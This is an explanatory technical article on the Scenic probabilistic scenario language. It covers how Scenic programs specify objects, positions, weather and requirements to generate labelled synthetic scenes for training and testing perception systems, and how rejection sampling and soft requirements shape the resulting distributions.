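# Probabilistic scenario programming languages for generating perception training and test scenes

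## What scenario programs are and why they are used for perception

A scenario program is a short piece of code that defines a probability distribution over scenes. A scene is one arrangement of objects and conditions, with every position, orientation, colour and weather value fixed. Each run of the program draws a new scene, which a simulator turns into an image with labels that record what the image contains and where. Engineers use these images to train and test perception systems, the software that turns data from cameras and other sensors into a description of a vehicle's or robot's surroundings.

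Scenic is the main language for writing these programs. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley first described it in 2018. It is open source and works with several driving simulators, including CARLA and MetaDrive. According to *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark that uses the language, Scenic programs can test a perception system alone, the prediction and planning software that depends on it, or a whole driving system.

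### Rare conditions and synthetic images

A car detector is a neural network that receives a camera image and outputs a box around each car. It learns from labelled examples, and most examples in the large driving datasets show clear weather by day. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime images and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night. The detectors lost up to 62.90% of their accuracy at night. Accuracy stayed comparatively stable for cars and fell most for buses. These figures are rough, because some of the loss may come from using different datasets for the clear and bad-weather images, and the fog images contained only 23 buses.

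Collecting more real images of the hard conditions is slow because the conditions are rare. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of unusual and difficult driving situations, an automated filter kept 0.1% of the available driving data, and manual review cut that to 0.03%. People must then label what remains. Some situations, such as a crash, are too dangerous to stage. Real weather also doesn't allow a controlled comparison. When fog arrives, for example, the light and traffic change too, and the camera crew cannot choose the fog's density.

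A simulator removes most of these obstacles. It holds a virtual world of roads, vehicles and weather, and renders the image that a camera at a given point would take. Because it stores the position of every object, it can also supply the labels. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) used the CARLA simulator to make 666 twenty-second recordings, 132,996 frames in all. Every frame exists in clear air and in three densities of fog, with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. The vehicles and labels are identical in all four versions, so any difference in a detector's output comes from the fog.

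For FogDrive, Panwar and colleagues started the camera car at a random point on the map and let CARLA's traffic software drive it and the surrounding vehicles. No labelled vehicle appears in 21.0% of the front-camera frames. Such frames are acceptable in a general training set, since a detector should cope with empty roads, but they are of little help to an engineer who needs a thousand images of one car half hidden behind another.

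Placing the cars at random is no better. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of drawing the positions and headings of twelve cars uniformly from all possible values. Many of the cars face sideways or backward, and some overlap. Discarding the bad scenes is impractical because so few good ones would remain. A car with a random heading points within 10 degrees of its lane's direction with probability 20/360, or 1 in 18, so all twelve do so about once in 10<sup>15</sup> draws. Requiring that the cars also stay on the road and not overlap makes acceptable scenes even rarer.

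Designers who place every car by hand get sensible scenes, but their patience limits how many they make and how much the scenes vary. A scenario program lets its author fix the structure that matters and randomize the rest. For bumper-to-bumper traffic, the author specifies lanes of cars that roughly follow the road, with gaps drawn from a plausible range. Fremont and colleagues did this in about twenty lines of Scenic, and each run generates a different traffic jam.

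### Random variables and conditions

Scenic is a probabilistic programming language, which means its variables can be random and the programmer can impose conditions on the outcome. Two lines of code show both features.

```
x = Range(0, 1)
require x > 0.5
```

The first line draws x uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. The second line is a requirement that discards every run in which x is 0.5 or less. The remaining values are still equally likely, so x is now uniform between 0.5 and 1. The density of x was originally 1 on (0, 1). The requirement holds with probability 1/2, and dividing by that probability gives a density of 2 on (0.5, 1), which again integrates to 1.

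A program for a street full of cars works the same way. It replaces the single number x with a long list of positions, headings, colours and weather values, and replaces "x > 0.5" with conditions such as "no two cars overlap" or "the first car is visible from the second".

Most people who use probabilistic languages use them for inference. They write a model of how some data arise, condition it on the data they observed, and compute which hidden causes could have produced those data. In computer vision, the data are an image and the hidden cause is the scene in front of the camera. Kulkarni, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2015) built a language for this purpose, *Picture*, and used it to recover three-dimensional faces, body poses and objects from images.

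Scenario programs are used to generate scenes, rather than to infer them from an observed image. Their conditions describe the kind of scene the author wants. The two tasks are formally similar, since both draw samples from a distribution narrowed by conditions, but inference is much harder. Only a tiny fraction of all possible scenes is compatible with a given photograph, so inference needs elaborate search. A much larger share of candidates satisfies a typical requirement in a scenario program, so redrawing until one passes is often good enough.

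### From program to test result

An engineer might want to know how a detector handles badly parked cars. A scenario program for this places the camera on a road, picks a random point on the visible stretch of curb, and puts a car next to it at an angle of 10 to 20 degrees to the curb. One run might sample a scene with a red hatchback 14 metres ahead, turned by 13 degrees, on a rainy evening. An interface passes these values to the simulator, which loads the car model, sets the weather and time of day, and renders the image. The simulator uses the same values to compute the label, which here is the rectangle that encloses the car in the image. A few hundred runs produce a labelled set of images of badly parked cars.

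For a test, the engineer runs the detector on the images and compares its boxes with the labels. Two measures are standard:

- Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object: true positives / (true positives + false positives).
- Recall is the share of the real objects that the detector found: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).

If an image contains one car and the detector outputs three boxes, one of them correct, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1. For training, the engineer adds the images to the training set, or replaces some of the existing images with them, and retrains the network. Either way, the result depends on the program. A precision of 80% on this set applies to the distribution of badly parked cars that this program defines, and a wider range of angles could give a different figure.

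If the detector is part of a moving vehicle, a missed car may be harmless in one frame and fatal in another, so engineers care about whether the vehicle braked in time, which counting boxes does not measure. A formal specification states such a requirement in a notation with an exact meaning, so software can check each simulation against it. For example, a specification might require that the vehicle always stay at least two metres from any pedestrian. Falsification is the search for a scene or simulation that violates the specification.

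### From general to concrete scenarios

A scenario program can specify almost every detail of a scene or almost none. Fremont and colleagues illustrate this spectrum with the example of a single car.

| Scenario | What the program fixes | What stays random |
|---|---|---|
| A car on the road | The car stands on a road | Where it stands, its model and colour |
| A badly parked car | The car is close to the curb and at an angle to it | Which stretch of curb, the exact angle, model and colour |
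| A car near a given point | The values of one known scene | Small shifts around those values |
| A car at a given point | Everything | Nothing |

A programmer can start with a very general program and add constraints until only the interesting cases remain, or start with a single scene, often one on which the detector has just failed, and let parts of it vary. For example, the programmer might vary only the colour of the car, then only the background, to see which change makes the failure disappear. Fremont and colleagues consider programs between these extremes probably the most useful, because a program such as the one for badly parked cars covers far more than slight variations of one scene but still describes a specific kind of situation.

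At the general end, a program can describe a system's whole operational design domain (ODD), the term vehicle standards use for the conditions in which its makers intend it to work. For a motorway assistant, these might be divided highways in daylight without snow. Such a program defines a distribution over the permitted conditions, so its author must also decide how often each one occurs.

Domain randomization also calls for broad distributions, but for a different reason. This training method varies the appearance and layout of synthetic images widely, often beyond what is realistic, so that the model does not come to depend on one simulator's textures or lighting. A program for domain randomization may deliberately go beyond the conditions that the system will meet, while a program that models an operating domain is meant to match them, so a program that is good for one purpose can be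 a poor choice for the other.

### Where the idea came from

Chip designers faced a similar problem before neural networks were trained on rendered streets. A processor has too many possible inputs to test them all, and arbitrary inputs rarely expose bugs, so engineers at IBM wrote test templates. A template might require every addition in a batch of tests to have at least one operand above 9999, and a constraint solver filled in the remaining details at random within the rules of the processor. Templates could also include requirements that applied only part of the time, such as that 30 percent of additions come to exactly zero. Scenic similarly has hard requirements, which hold in every scene, and soft requirements, which hold with at least a stated probability.

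The scene grammar comes from computer graphics and vision. Like a grammar for sentences, it consists of rules that break a whole into parts, so a bedroom becomes walls and furniture, and a desk may hold a monitor. Vision researchers had used such grammars to recover the structure of a room from a photograph. *Configurable 3D Scene Synthesis and 2D Image Rendering with Per-Pixel Ground Truth* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2017) used one to generate new rooms, because labelled images were scarce. The most widely used set of indoor colour-and-depth images had only 1,449 labelled pairs. Each choice in the paper's grammar has a probability, and additional terms make a layout less likely when, for example, a piece of furniture stands at an unusual distance from the wall. A renderer then produces the images along with the depth, surface direction and object identity at each pixel.

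Jiang and colleagues learned the probabilities from existing collections of room layouts and object models. Someone writing a scenario program normally specifies them directly, so they can easily request a situation that no collection contains, but they are also responsible for the quality of the distribution.

Programming languages for random shapes and scenes appeared in the same period. Ritchie's *Quicksand* applied probabilistic programming to procedural modelling, the practice of producing digital objects by code. One of its programs builds spaceships from randomly sized boxes, attaches wings and fins at random, and favours ships whose width and length are close to ten units, so it already generates objects under a condition. But neither Quicksand nor Picture had special syntax for spatial relations, so a phrase such as "left of the parked car, facing along the road" would have taken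 several lines of geometry code.

Scenic supplied that vocabulary. A Berkeley technical report first described it in April 2018, and a paper followed in 2019 at PLDI, a leading programming languages conference. Both dealt with still scenes. In 2020, Fremont and colleagues extended the language to objects that move and react over time, and connected it to VerifAI, a toolkit that checks simulations against formal specifications. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2023) published the journal version in *Machine Learning*. Other groups have since built on the language. *VAST* (2026), a toolchain for validating autonomous vehicles that share data with each other and with the road, uses Scenic to generate its test scenes because one program yields many concrete scenes and because distributions and constraints are core features of the language.

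## How a program describes objects, positions and conditions

The badly parked car takes six lines of Scenic, and those lines use most of what the language offers for describing a still scene. A simpler program, in the syntax of the current version, Scenic 3, puts two cars on a road:

```
model scenic.simulators.gta.model
ego = new Car
new Car
```

The `model` line loads a simulator library, here the one for Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V), the video game Fremont and colleagues used to render their images. Scenic itself contains only general geometry, so the library supplies the map and object types. The next line creates a car and assigns it to `ego`, a reserved name for the scene's reference object. The GTA V interface places the camera at this car. The last line creates another car to appear in the camera's view.

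Programs in older papers leave out the word `new`, and the oldest ones use `(10, 20)` where current programs use `Range(10, 20)`.

### Classes, regions and vector fields

The program gives no position for either car, yet both stand on a road and face along it. Their class, `Car`, has default values that take care of this. In slightly simplified form, the class looks like this:

```
class Car:
    position: new Point on road
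    parentOrientation: roadDirection at self.position
    model: CarModel.defaultModel()
    width: self.model.width
    length: self.model.length
```

In Scenic, `road` is a region, meaning a set of points in space. The default position is a uniformly random point in that region, so a wide avenue gets more cars on average than a narrow street of the same length. `roadDirection` is a vector field that assigns the normal direction of traffic to every point on the map. `at` looks up the field's value at one point, and `self.position` is the position of the car being created. By default, the car therefore faces the normal direction of traffic at its position.

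By default, the library picks a car's model from 13 types in the game, all equally likely, and draws its colour from statistics on real cars. Scenic evaluates the defaults again for each new object, so the two cars usually differ in place, type and colour. An author can use `with` to override any default, as in `new Car with width 2`, or to set properties that have no meaning in Scenic but that a particular simulator uses.

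`Car` inherits from three built-in classes. A `Point` has a position, an `OrientedPoint` also has an orientation, and an `Object` adds a size and a shape. Only objects appear in the finished scene; the program uses the other two classes to help construct it.

### Parking the car badly

An `OrientedPoint` is what the parked car needs, because it can mark a place on the curb and the direction of the curb there. The complete program is:

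```
model scenic.simulators.gta.model
ego = new Car
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
tilt = Uniform(1, -1) * Range(10, 20) deg
new Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing tilt relative to roadDirection
```

`curb` is another region from the library, and `visible curb` is the part of it within the ego car's view. The third line picks a random point there, called `spot`. Its direction comes from the curb's preferred orientation, a vector field that runs along the road.

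A position and a direction together define a local coordinate system, with one axis pointing ahead and the other to the right. `left of spot by 0.5` uses this system to put the car half a metre from the curb on the road side. The same phrase works on any street, straight or curved, whereas map coordinates would require a different offset for each direction.

The variable `tilt` holds the angle. `Range(10, 20) deg` draws a value between 10 and 20 degrees, and `Uniform(1, -1)` chooses its sign, so the car may point toward the curb or away from it. `Range(-20, 20)` would be shorter, but half of the cars would then be within 10 degrees of the correct direction. `tilt` has one value per scene, so a second parked car that used it would have the same angle. An author who wants two independent angles has to write the random expression again.

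The phrase `relative to roadDirection` makes Scenic measure the 15-degree angle from the direction of the road. Without it, Scenic would measure the angle from north on the map, and a car on an east-west street would stand almost across the road. Because `roadDirection` differs from place to place, Scenic needs a position to work out the car's direction, and it uses the position of the car that the line creates. Writing `relative to ego` would measure the angle from the direction the camera car faces.

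The half metre is exact only for a car parallel to the curb, because Scenic calculates the offset from the car's width and ignores its angle. If a car is 2 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, Scenic places its centre 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 metres from the curb. At an angle of 10 degrees, the car's nearest corner is about 12 centimetres short of the curb. At 15 degrees, the corner extends 1 × cos 15° + 2.25 × sin 15° ≈ 1.55 metres from the centre towards the curb, so it crosses the curb by about 5 centimetres. That may be fine for a badly parked car, but a user who wants a guaranteed gap must use a larger offset or add a requirement.

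### Why Scenic uses specifiers

`left of spot by 0.5` and `facing tilt relative to roadDirection` are specifiers, phrases that set one or more properties of an object. Scenic has many specifiers because people describe positions in many ways. Scenic's tutorial lists seven such descriptions, including "3 m west of the taxi", "3 m left of the taxi", "one lane left of the taxi" and "10 m along the road from the taxi". These can refer to different places. For instance, if the taxi is at an angle in its lane, the point 3 m to its left may not be in the neighbouring lane.

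Different descriptions of a new object depend on different facts about it. In Scenic, a car's position is its centre, so placing its side half a metre from the curb requires its width, which depends on the model. Turning a car toward a landmark requires the car's position. In an ordinary object-oriented language, the programmer would choose a model, look up its width, calculate the centre and then pass the centre and model to the function that creates the car. A special function for "car left of a point" would hide those steps, but the programmer would need another function for every combination of descriptions.

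With specifiers, a programmer lists the descriptions in any order and Scenic works out the calculation. Each specifier has a fixed list of the properties it sets and the properties it depends on. Each property it sets has a priority, with 1 as the highest. The following entries come from Scenic's *Specifiers Reference*.

| Specifier | Sets (priority) | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| `with model M` | model (1) | nothing |
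| `at (x, y)` | position (1) | nothing |
| `left of spot by 0.5` | position (1), parent orientation (3) | width |
| `left of (x, y)` | position (1) | width, orientation |
| `on road` | position (1), parent orientation (2) | the object's base point and contact settings |
| `facing roadDirection` | yaw, pitch and roll (1) | position, parent orientation |

Scenic measures yaw, pitch and roll relative to an object's parent orientation. Yaw turns the object left or right, while pitch and roll tilt it. `left of spot` copies the parent orientation from `spot`, so a car beside the curb lines up with the curb by default. The specifier sets this orientation with low priority, so other specifiers can override it.

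### How Scenic resolves the specifiers

For each new object, Scenic goes through the following steps.

1. It collects all the properties that the specifiers set, along with those that the class defines.
2. It resolves conflicts by priority. When two specifiers set the same property, the higher priority wins, and a tie is an error. `new Car at (0, 0), left of spot` fails because both specifiers set the position with priority 1. The exception is `on`, which can adjust a position that another specifier has already set.
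3. It fills the gaps with default values from the class. A default in a subclass overrides one in the class above it.
4. It builds a dependency graph, with an arrow from each specifier to every other specifier that uses its result. Default values count as specifiers here.
5. It checks the graph for cycles and reports an error if it finds one.
6. It sorts the graph so that each specifier comes after everything it depends on, and then evaluates the specifiers in that order.

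A bus near the curb shows the steps at work:

```
new Car left of spot by 0.5,
    with model CarModel.models['BUS']
```

`left of` sets the position and, with priority 3, the parent orientation. `with` sets the model. The class has defaults for all three, but any specifier in the line overrides a default. The line doesn't specify width or length, so Scenic uses their defaults, `self.model.width` and `self.model.length`.

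The position depends on the width, and the width depends on the model. Scenic therefore evaluates the model first, then the width, then the position, even though `left of` comes first in the code. If the bus is 2.5 metres wide, its centre is 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75 metres from the curb. Without the second line, Scenic would choose a model at random, and a car 1.8 metres wide would have its centre 1.4 metres from the curb. If the code also included the `facing` phrase from the badly parked car example, Scenic would evaluate that phrase last, because the road direction depends on the position.

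Some combinations have no valid order. Fremont and colleagues give an example that looks like this in current syntax:

```
new Car left of (0, 0), facing roadDirection
```

The point (0, 0) has no direction, so "left" means the car's own left, and the car's position depends on its orientation. But `facing roadDirection` uses the road direction at the car's position, so the orientation also depends on the position. Scenic rejects the program because of this circular dependency. The badly parked car avoids the problem because `spot` has a direction, which defines "left" before the car has an orientation. For the same reason, the car's angle doesn't affect its offset from the curb.

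### Time of day and weather

Some conditions belong to the whole scene and not to any object. An author sets them with global parameters:

```
param time = Range(8, 20) * 60
param weather = Discrete({'EXTRASUNNY': 3, 'RAIN': 1})
```

The GTA V interface counts time in minutes from midnight, so the first line draws a time between 8 in the morning and 8 in the evening. The second line gives sunshine a weight of 3 and rain a weight of 1, so a quarter of the scenes are rainy. The game offers 14 kinds of weather. According to Scenic's *Statements Reference*, these parameters have no meaning within the language, which just includes their values in the scene. The simulator interface turns `'RAIN'` into rain, so a misspelt name may go unnoticed until the simulator runs.

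Since the parameters are separate from the objects, the same arrangement of cars can be reused under any conditions. Fremont and colleagues turned a general program for four cars into one for poor driving conditions by adding two lines, one for rain and one for midnight. A user can also change a parameter from the command line without editing the program.

### Mutation of a fixed scene

Mutation starts from a scene that is already complete and adds noise to it. Fremont and colleagues wrote such a program for an image that their detector had misclassified. With rounded numbers, and without the settings that fix the camera car's model and the other car's colour, it looks like this:

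```
param time = 12 * 60
param weather = 'EXTRASUNNY'
ego = new Car at (-628.8, -540.6), facing 0.8 deg
new Car at (-625.4, -530.8), facing 8.3 deg,
    with model CarModel.models['DOMINATOR']
mutate
```

Without the last line, the original program reproduces the misclassified scene exactly. `mutate` adds normally distributed random numbers to the position and orientation of every object. Scenic's *Syntax Guide* gives the default standard deviations as 1 metre along each horizontal axis and 5 degrees of yaw, with no change in height, pitch or roll. About two thirds of the yaw changes are therefore smaller than 5 degrees, and about one in twenty exceeds 10 degrees. `mutate taxi by 2` would change only the object called `taxi` and double the standard deviations. The programmer can also set the standard deviations for position and orientation separately.

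Scenic adds the noise after it has evaluated all the specifiers and draws it independently for each object, so the noise can break the relations in the program. If an author mutates the badly parked car with the default settings, about 31% of the draws move it toward the curb by at least half a metre, which is its entire offset. Moving `spot` instead would have kept the car at the right distance, because Scenic computes the car's position from it. Mutation suits scenes with fixed coordinates, such as a reconstruction of a known failure, better than scenes in which the relations between objects matter. Scenic checks the program's requirements after adding the noise, so it discards a mutated scene in which two cars overlap.

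### No branching on random values

Scenic programs can contain Python's `if` statements, loops and functions, but in ordinary code, neither an `if` nor a loop may depend on a random value. For example, when the weather is random, a program can't use an `if` to add a pedestrian with an umbrella when it rains, and it can't use a loop to create a random number of parked cars. This restriction doesn't apply to code for an object's behaviour over time, such as the code in Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios* example that makes a badly parked car pull out as the ego car approaches.

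In return, the structure of a scene is known before sampling starts. Every run creates the same objects with the same specifiers, and only the values differ. Scenic can therefore examine the geometry in advance and rule out positions that could never satisfy the requirements, such as places where a car would not fit on the road, which makes sampling faster. This analysis would be much harder in a general-purpose probabilistic language, where each random branch could produce a different set of objects.

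Authors can often get around the restriction. The badly parked car needs a choice between left and right, and the program makes it by multiplying by `Uniform(1, -1)`, with no `if` involved. Random choices from a list are also possible. To place a car on a random two-lane road, an author can write:

```
candidates = filter(lambda r: len(r.lanes) == 2, network.roads)
road = Uniform(*candidates)
ego = new Car on road
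```

`filter` keeps the roads with exactly two lanes, and `Uniform` picks one of them. This program uses Scenic's general driving library, where `network` is the road map. The restriction matters more when the number of objects should vary. An author who wants streets with two, five or ten parked cars normally writes one program with the number of cars as a parameter and runs it once for each value.

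### Three dimensions and exact shapes

Until version 3, Scenic treated the world as flat. An object had a single angle, its heading, and Scenic represented its shape by a bounding box, the rectangle that encloses it when seen from above. Two objects collided if their boxes overlapped. This is adequate for most traffic, but *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa et al., 2023) gives the example of a chair tucked under a table. The chair and the table don't touch, but their boxes overlap, so Scenic 2 could never generate the scene because it rejected every attempt as a collision.

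Scenic 3 can give each object an exact shape as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. It loads meshes from standard 3D files and has ready-made classes for simple shapes such as spheres and cones. It then tests whether the surfaces themselves intersect, so a chair can fit in the empty space under a table top. These tests take a lot of computation, so Scenic first looks for simple cases that it can settle quickly. Vin and colleagues found that this made sampling 10 to 1,000 times faster.

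Yaw, pitch and roll replaced the single heading. Scenic starts from the parent orientation, applies the yaw around the vertical axis, then the pitch around the resulting sideways axis, and finally the roll around the resulting lengthwise axis. By default, the parent orientation is that of the map. An object that takes its parent orientation from another object inherits that object's tilt, which makes rotations easy to combine. For example, `new Object ahead of plane by 100, with roll 180 deg` creates an object 100 metres in front of an aircraft, pointing the same way but upside down.

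Some phrases that were clear on a flat map became ambiguous in 3D. An aircraft "facing toward" a runway might only be turned toward it, or might also have its nose down. In Scenic 3, the specifier `facing toward` sets only the yaw, while `facing directly toward` also sets the pitch.

The specifier `on` also changed. In Scenic 2 it put an object's centre on a surface, which in three dimensions would sink a chair halfway into the floor. It now puts the object's base on the surface. The base is by default the middle of the underside of the object's bounding box, but a class can choose another point. A painting, for example, can have its base at the back so that it hangs on a wall.

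Vin and colleagues use two cars on an uneven mountain road to explain a further problem. `ahead of` can put one car 10 metres in front of the other, but if the road rises, the car ends up inside the hill. `on road` puts a car properly on the surface but at a random place. Under the rules of Scenic 2, the two specifiers conflicted because both set the position. In Scenic 3 an author can combine them:

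```
new Car ahead of ego by 10, on road
```

Here `on` acts as a modifying specifier. Scenic first computes the point 10 metres ahead and then projects it onto the road, so the final distance may differ slightly from 10 metres. Both specifiers also specify a parent orientation, `on` with priority 2 and `ahead of` with priority 3. The lower number takes precedence, so the new car tilts with the road rather than with the car behind it.

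An explicit value still overrides both. A tutorial program scatters rocks and pipes over hilly ground as an obstacle course for a Mars rover. By default, `on ground` would tilt each pipe to match the slope. To keep the pipes level and partly buried, the program sets their parent orientation to that of the map, and this setting has priority 1.

Vin and colleagues combined these features in a model of a room for testing a robot vacuum cleaner. The room has a couch, a coffee table, toys on the floor, and a dining table of random size with three chairs tucked in and a fourth lying on its side. `left of` and `right of` put the chairs on the correct sides of the table, and `on` puts them on the floor. `mutate` then shifts and turns the furniture slightly. In some scenes, a toy lies under the dining table or the robot starts under the coffee table. Scenic 2 would not have allowed this because it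 treated objects as flat boxes.

### Changes that affect older programs

An old program can have a different meaning in Scenic 3, even after someone has added `new` in the right places. The list of changes for Scenic 3.0.0 includes a correction to `left of` when the reference is another object. Earlier versions ignored that object's size, contrary to the documentation. A car "1 metre left of" a taxi 1.8 metres wide was 1 metre from the taxi's centre line, which left a gap of 10 centimetres. The gap is now 1 metre. Scenic 3 also no longer requires every object to be visible from the ego car. The `Car` class for GTA V restores that rule for cars, but with another library a program might now produce images in which the intended car is out of view.

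The current version of Scenic is 3.1.1, and the latest release on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, dates from 7 May 2026. The 3.1 series does not change the specifiers. The release notes for Scenic 3.1.0 list an interface to the MetaDrive simulator, an experimental way to describe sensors in CARLA and MetaDrive, and a `record` statement that can save data directly to files. The names `str`, `int` and `float` are now reserved, so a program that uses one as a variable name no longer runs.

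Version 3.1.0 corrected the road direction on shoulders and inside intersections in the general driving library. It had defaulted to 0, which means north, and now follows the road. In earlier versions, a car parked on a shoulder at "10 to 20 degrees relative to the road" could therefore have stood at 10 to 20 degrees from north. Images still in use from such programs are worth checking for wrong car angles.

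## Which distribution a program defines and how scenes are drawn from it

How often a given scene appears in Scenic's output depends on both the program's random expressions, which specify how Scenic draws each value, and its requirements. Every program has requirements because Scenic adds several of its own.

Suppose Scenic runs a program once and ignores the requirements. It makes every random choice in the code, and the probability of the run is the product of the probabilities of those choices. If rain has a probability of 1/4 and a particular car model has a probability of 1/13, a run with both has a probability of 1/52. For continuous values such as positions, the product uses probability densities instead.

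As with `require x > 0.5`, Fremont and colleagues discard the runs that violate a requirement and rescale the density of the rest. Let f(s) be the density of scene s before the requirements apply, and let a be the probability that a run satisfies all of them. The final density is f(s)/a if s satisfies the requirements, and 0 if it doesn't.

Any two acceptable scenes keep their relative probabilities, since both densities are divided by the same a. The relative probabilities of whole categories of scenes can change, because the requirements may discard half of one category and hardly any of another.

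### Built-in requirements

Scenic's source code contains three kinds of built-in check:

- Containment: each object must lie entirely within its container. By default this is the workspace, a region that marks the usable part of the simulated world.
- Collision: no two objects may overlap, unless one of them has the property `allowCollisions`.
- Visibility: the ego object must be able to see every object that has the property `requireVisible`, as cars in the GTA V library do by default.

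Vin and colleagues explain that Scenic 2 treated an object as visible if a corner of its bounding box lay within the viewer's field of view, so a car completely hidden behind a bus could count as visible. Scenic 3 traces rays from the viewer and takes obstructions into account. The same program can therefore define different distributions in the two versions.

### How requirements shift other variables

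A requirement can change the distribution of variables that do not appear in it. For example, a map might have two straight roads of equal length, one 4 metres wide and the other 8 metres wide. A car's default position is uniform over the road area, so a third of the draws fall on the narrow road. If the car is 2 metres wide and parallel to the road, requiring the whole car to be on the road means its centre must be at least 1 metre from each edge. That leaves a strip 2 metres wide on the narrow road and 6 metres wide on the other. Ignoring the ends of the roads, the narrow road's share falls from 33% to 25%.

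For a bus 3 metres wide, the strips are 1 and 5 metres wide, and the narrow road's share falls to 17%. If the program chooses cars and buses equally often, buses make up 43% of the accepted scenes, because two thirds of the car positions are acceptable but only half of the bus positions are.

Even when a program chooses the road first, with equal probability, 40% of the accepted scenes are on the narrow road and 60% are on the wide one, because half of the car positions on the narrow road are acceptable, compared with three quarters on the wide road. An author who needs equal numbers can write one program for each road and generate the same number of scenes from each.

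Visibility similarly affects the camera's position. In the program that puts two cars on a road, Scenic draws both positions from the whole map and keeps the scene only if the camera car can see the other car. A camera at a large junction might have 2,000 square metres of road in view, and one in a side street 500. The other car is four times as likely to be in view from the junction, so the accepted scenes favour that camera position by 4 to 1. Writing `new Car on visible road` also puts the other car in view but defines a different distribution, because Scenic draws that car's position only from the road the camera can see. The two camera positions then remain equally likely, apart from the effect of the other requirements.

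In the badly parked car example, a requirement can narrow a range specified in the code. Fremont and colleagues required cars in their GTA V study to lie entirely on the road. If the road region ends exactly at the curb, this requirement rejects every scene in which a corner of the car crosses it. With the offset of half a metre, a car 2 metres wide and 4.5 metres long crosses a straight curb at any angle above about 13.6 degrees. Accepted scenes with this car would therefore contain only angles from 10 to 13.6 degrees, although the code specifies 10 to 20. A smaller car, 1.6 by 3.5 metres, stays on the road up to about 17.9 degrees, so small cars would also be more common in the accepted scenes. An offset of 0.75 metres would preserve the full range for both cars.

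Selecting images by hand changes the distribution in the same way as adding a requirement to the program. Fremont and colleagues extracted the GTA V roads from a picture of the game's map, and errors in the extracted roads put some cars on sidewalks and medians. They removed those images by hand, so the final images follow the program's distribution further conditioned on their judgement.

### Rejection sampling

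Scenic draws from the conditioned distribution by rejection sampling, which means drawing scenes repeatedly and discarding those that break a requirement. Scenic's *Scene Generation* documentation describes the procedure:

1. Decide which of the author's requirements to enforce for this scene. Hard requirements always apply, and soft ones apply with a stated probability.
2. Obtain any external parameters, the values that a search algorithm chooses.
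3. Draw all the other random values.
4. Check the requirements. If the scene breaks one, discard it and go back to step 2.

For a program without soft requirements or external parameters, rejection sampling produces exactly the distribution f(s)/a, because each draw follows f and discarding unacceptable scenes doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others. It also places almost no restrictions on the requirements, because Scenic only has to check whether a finished scene satisfies them.

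The drawback is that Scenic may need many draws to produce one scene. At an acceptance rate of a, it needs 1/a draws per scene on average. If it accepts 1 draw in 200, the average is 200 draws, and about one scene in twenty takes more than 600.

Acceptance rates fall quickly as objects are added. If each car is placed independently and has a 2/3 chance of lying fully on the road, it takes about 5 draws on average to get a valid scene with four cars, 58 with ten and 3,325 with twenty. Rejecting scenes with collisions lowers the rate further.

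Scenic's `generate` function stops after 2,000 draws by default. With an acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000, about 14% of calls reach this limit without finding a scene. Every call fails if the requirements contradict each other, or if one of them can be satisfied only with probability zero, such as `require x == 0.5` for a continuous variable x. A failed call therefore doesn't prove that no valid scene exists.

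### Soft requirements

Fremont and colleagues suggest soft requirements for training sets that need enough examples of a particular condition. For instance, an author might want a car on the right side of the road in at least 90% of the images. The syntax puts the probability in brackets:

```
require[0.5] taxi can see ego
```

`require[p] B` makes Scenic enforce condition B with probability p and ignore it otherwise. B can still hold by chance when Scenic ignores it. The final frequency of B therefore depends on p, on the probability q that B holds in a scene that meets all the other requirements, and on how often Scenic randomly decides whether to enforce B.

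In the documented procedure, Scenic tosses it once per accepted scene. The toss belongs to step 1, and a rejection leads back only to step 2, so the decision stands until a scene passes. B holds in all the scenes for which Scenic enforces it, a share p of the total. It also holds in a fraction q of the remaining 1 − p. The overall probability is

p + (1 − p)q,

which is never less than p.

The formal semantics in the appendix to Fremont and colleagues' 2019 paper make the toss part of each run. If Scenic enforces B and B fails, the run disappears together with its toss, and the next run gets a new one. Such failures have a probability of p(1 − q), so the remaining runs have a total probability of 1 − p + pq. Runs in which B holds always survive this requirement, and their total probability is q. After renormalization, B holds with probability

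q / (1 − p + pq).

This can be well below p, because only runs that enforce B can be rejected for violating it. Discarding those runs leaves too large a share of runs that don't enforce B.

| p | q | One toss per accepted scene | New toss after each rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

With a new toss each time, B reaches probability p only if q is at least p/(1 + p), which is one third when p is 0.5. According to the paper, its definition ensures a probability of at least p. The procedure in the documentation does ensure this, but the rules in the appendix do not when B is rare.

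Tossing once gives the stronger guarantee but takes more draws. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, with no other requirements, it needs an average of 5.5 draws per scene (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1), while tossing again after each rejection needs about 1.8.

The limit of 2,000 draws can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose p is 0.5, q is 0.001, and a script calls `generate` again whenever a call fails. Each new call tosses the coin again, and almost all failed calls are ones that enforced B, so B holds in about 46% of the finished scenes, below the specified 50%.

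A soft requirement sets a minimum, so an author who wants B to hold in an exact share t of the scenes has to account for scenes that would satisfy B anyway. If q is the share that satisfies B without the requirement, p should be (t − q)/(1 − q), which is 0.44 for t = 0.5 and q = 0.1. The author can estimate q by generating scenes without the soft requirement and counting how many satisfy B.

### Pruning

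Before sampling, pruning removes positions that could never satisfy the requirements. According to the journal version of Fremont and colleagues' paper, Scenic first compiles a program into a graph in which each random expression points to the values it depends on. Before sampling an expression, Scenic draws those values. To prune, it searches the graph for certain geometric patterns, such as a car at a uniformly random point on a road, and replaces the region with a smaller one.

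Pruning must be sound, meaning it never removes a position that an acceptable scene could use. It must also keep the relative probabilities of the remaining positions unchanged, as a uniform distribution over a smaller region does. If both conditions hold, the distribution of scenes that pass the usual checks is the same as it was before pruning.

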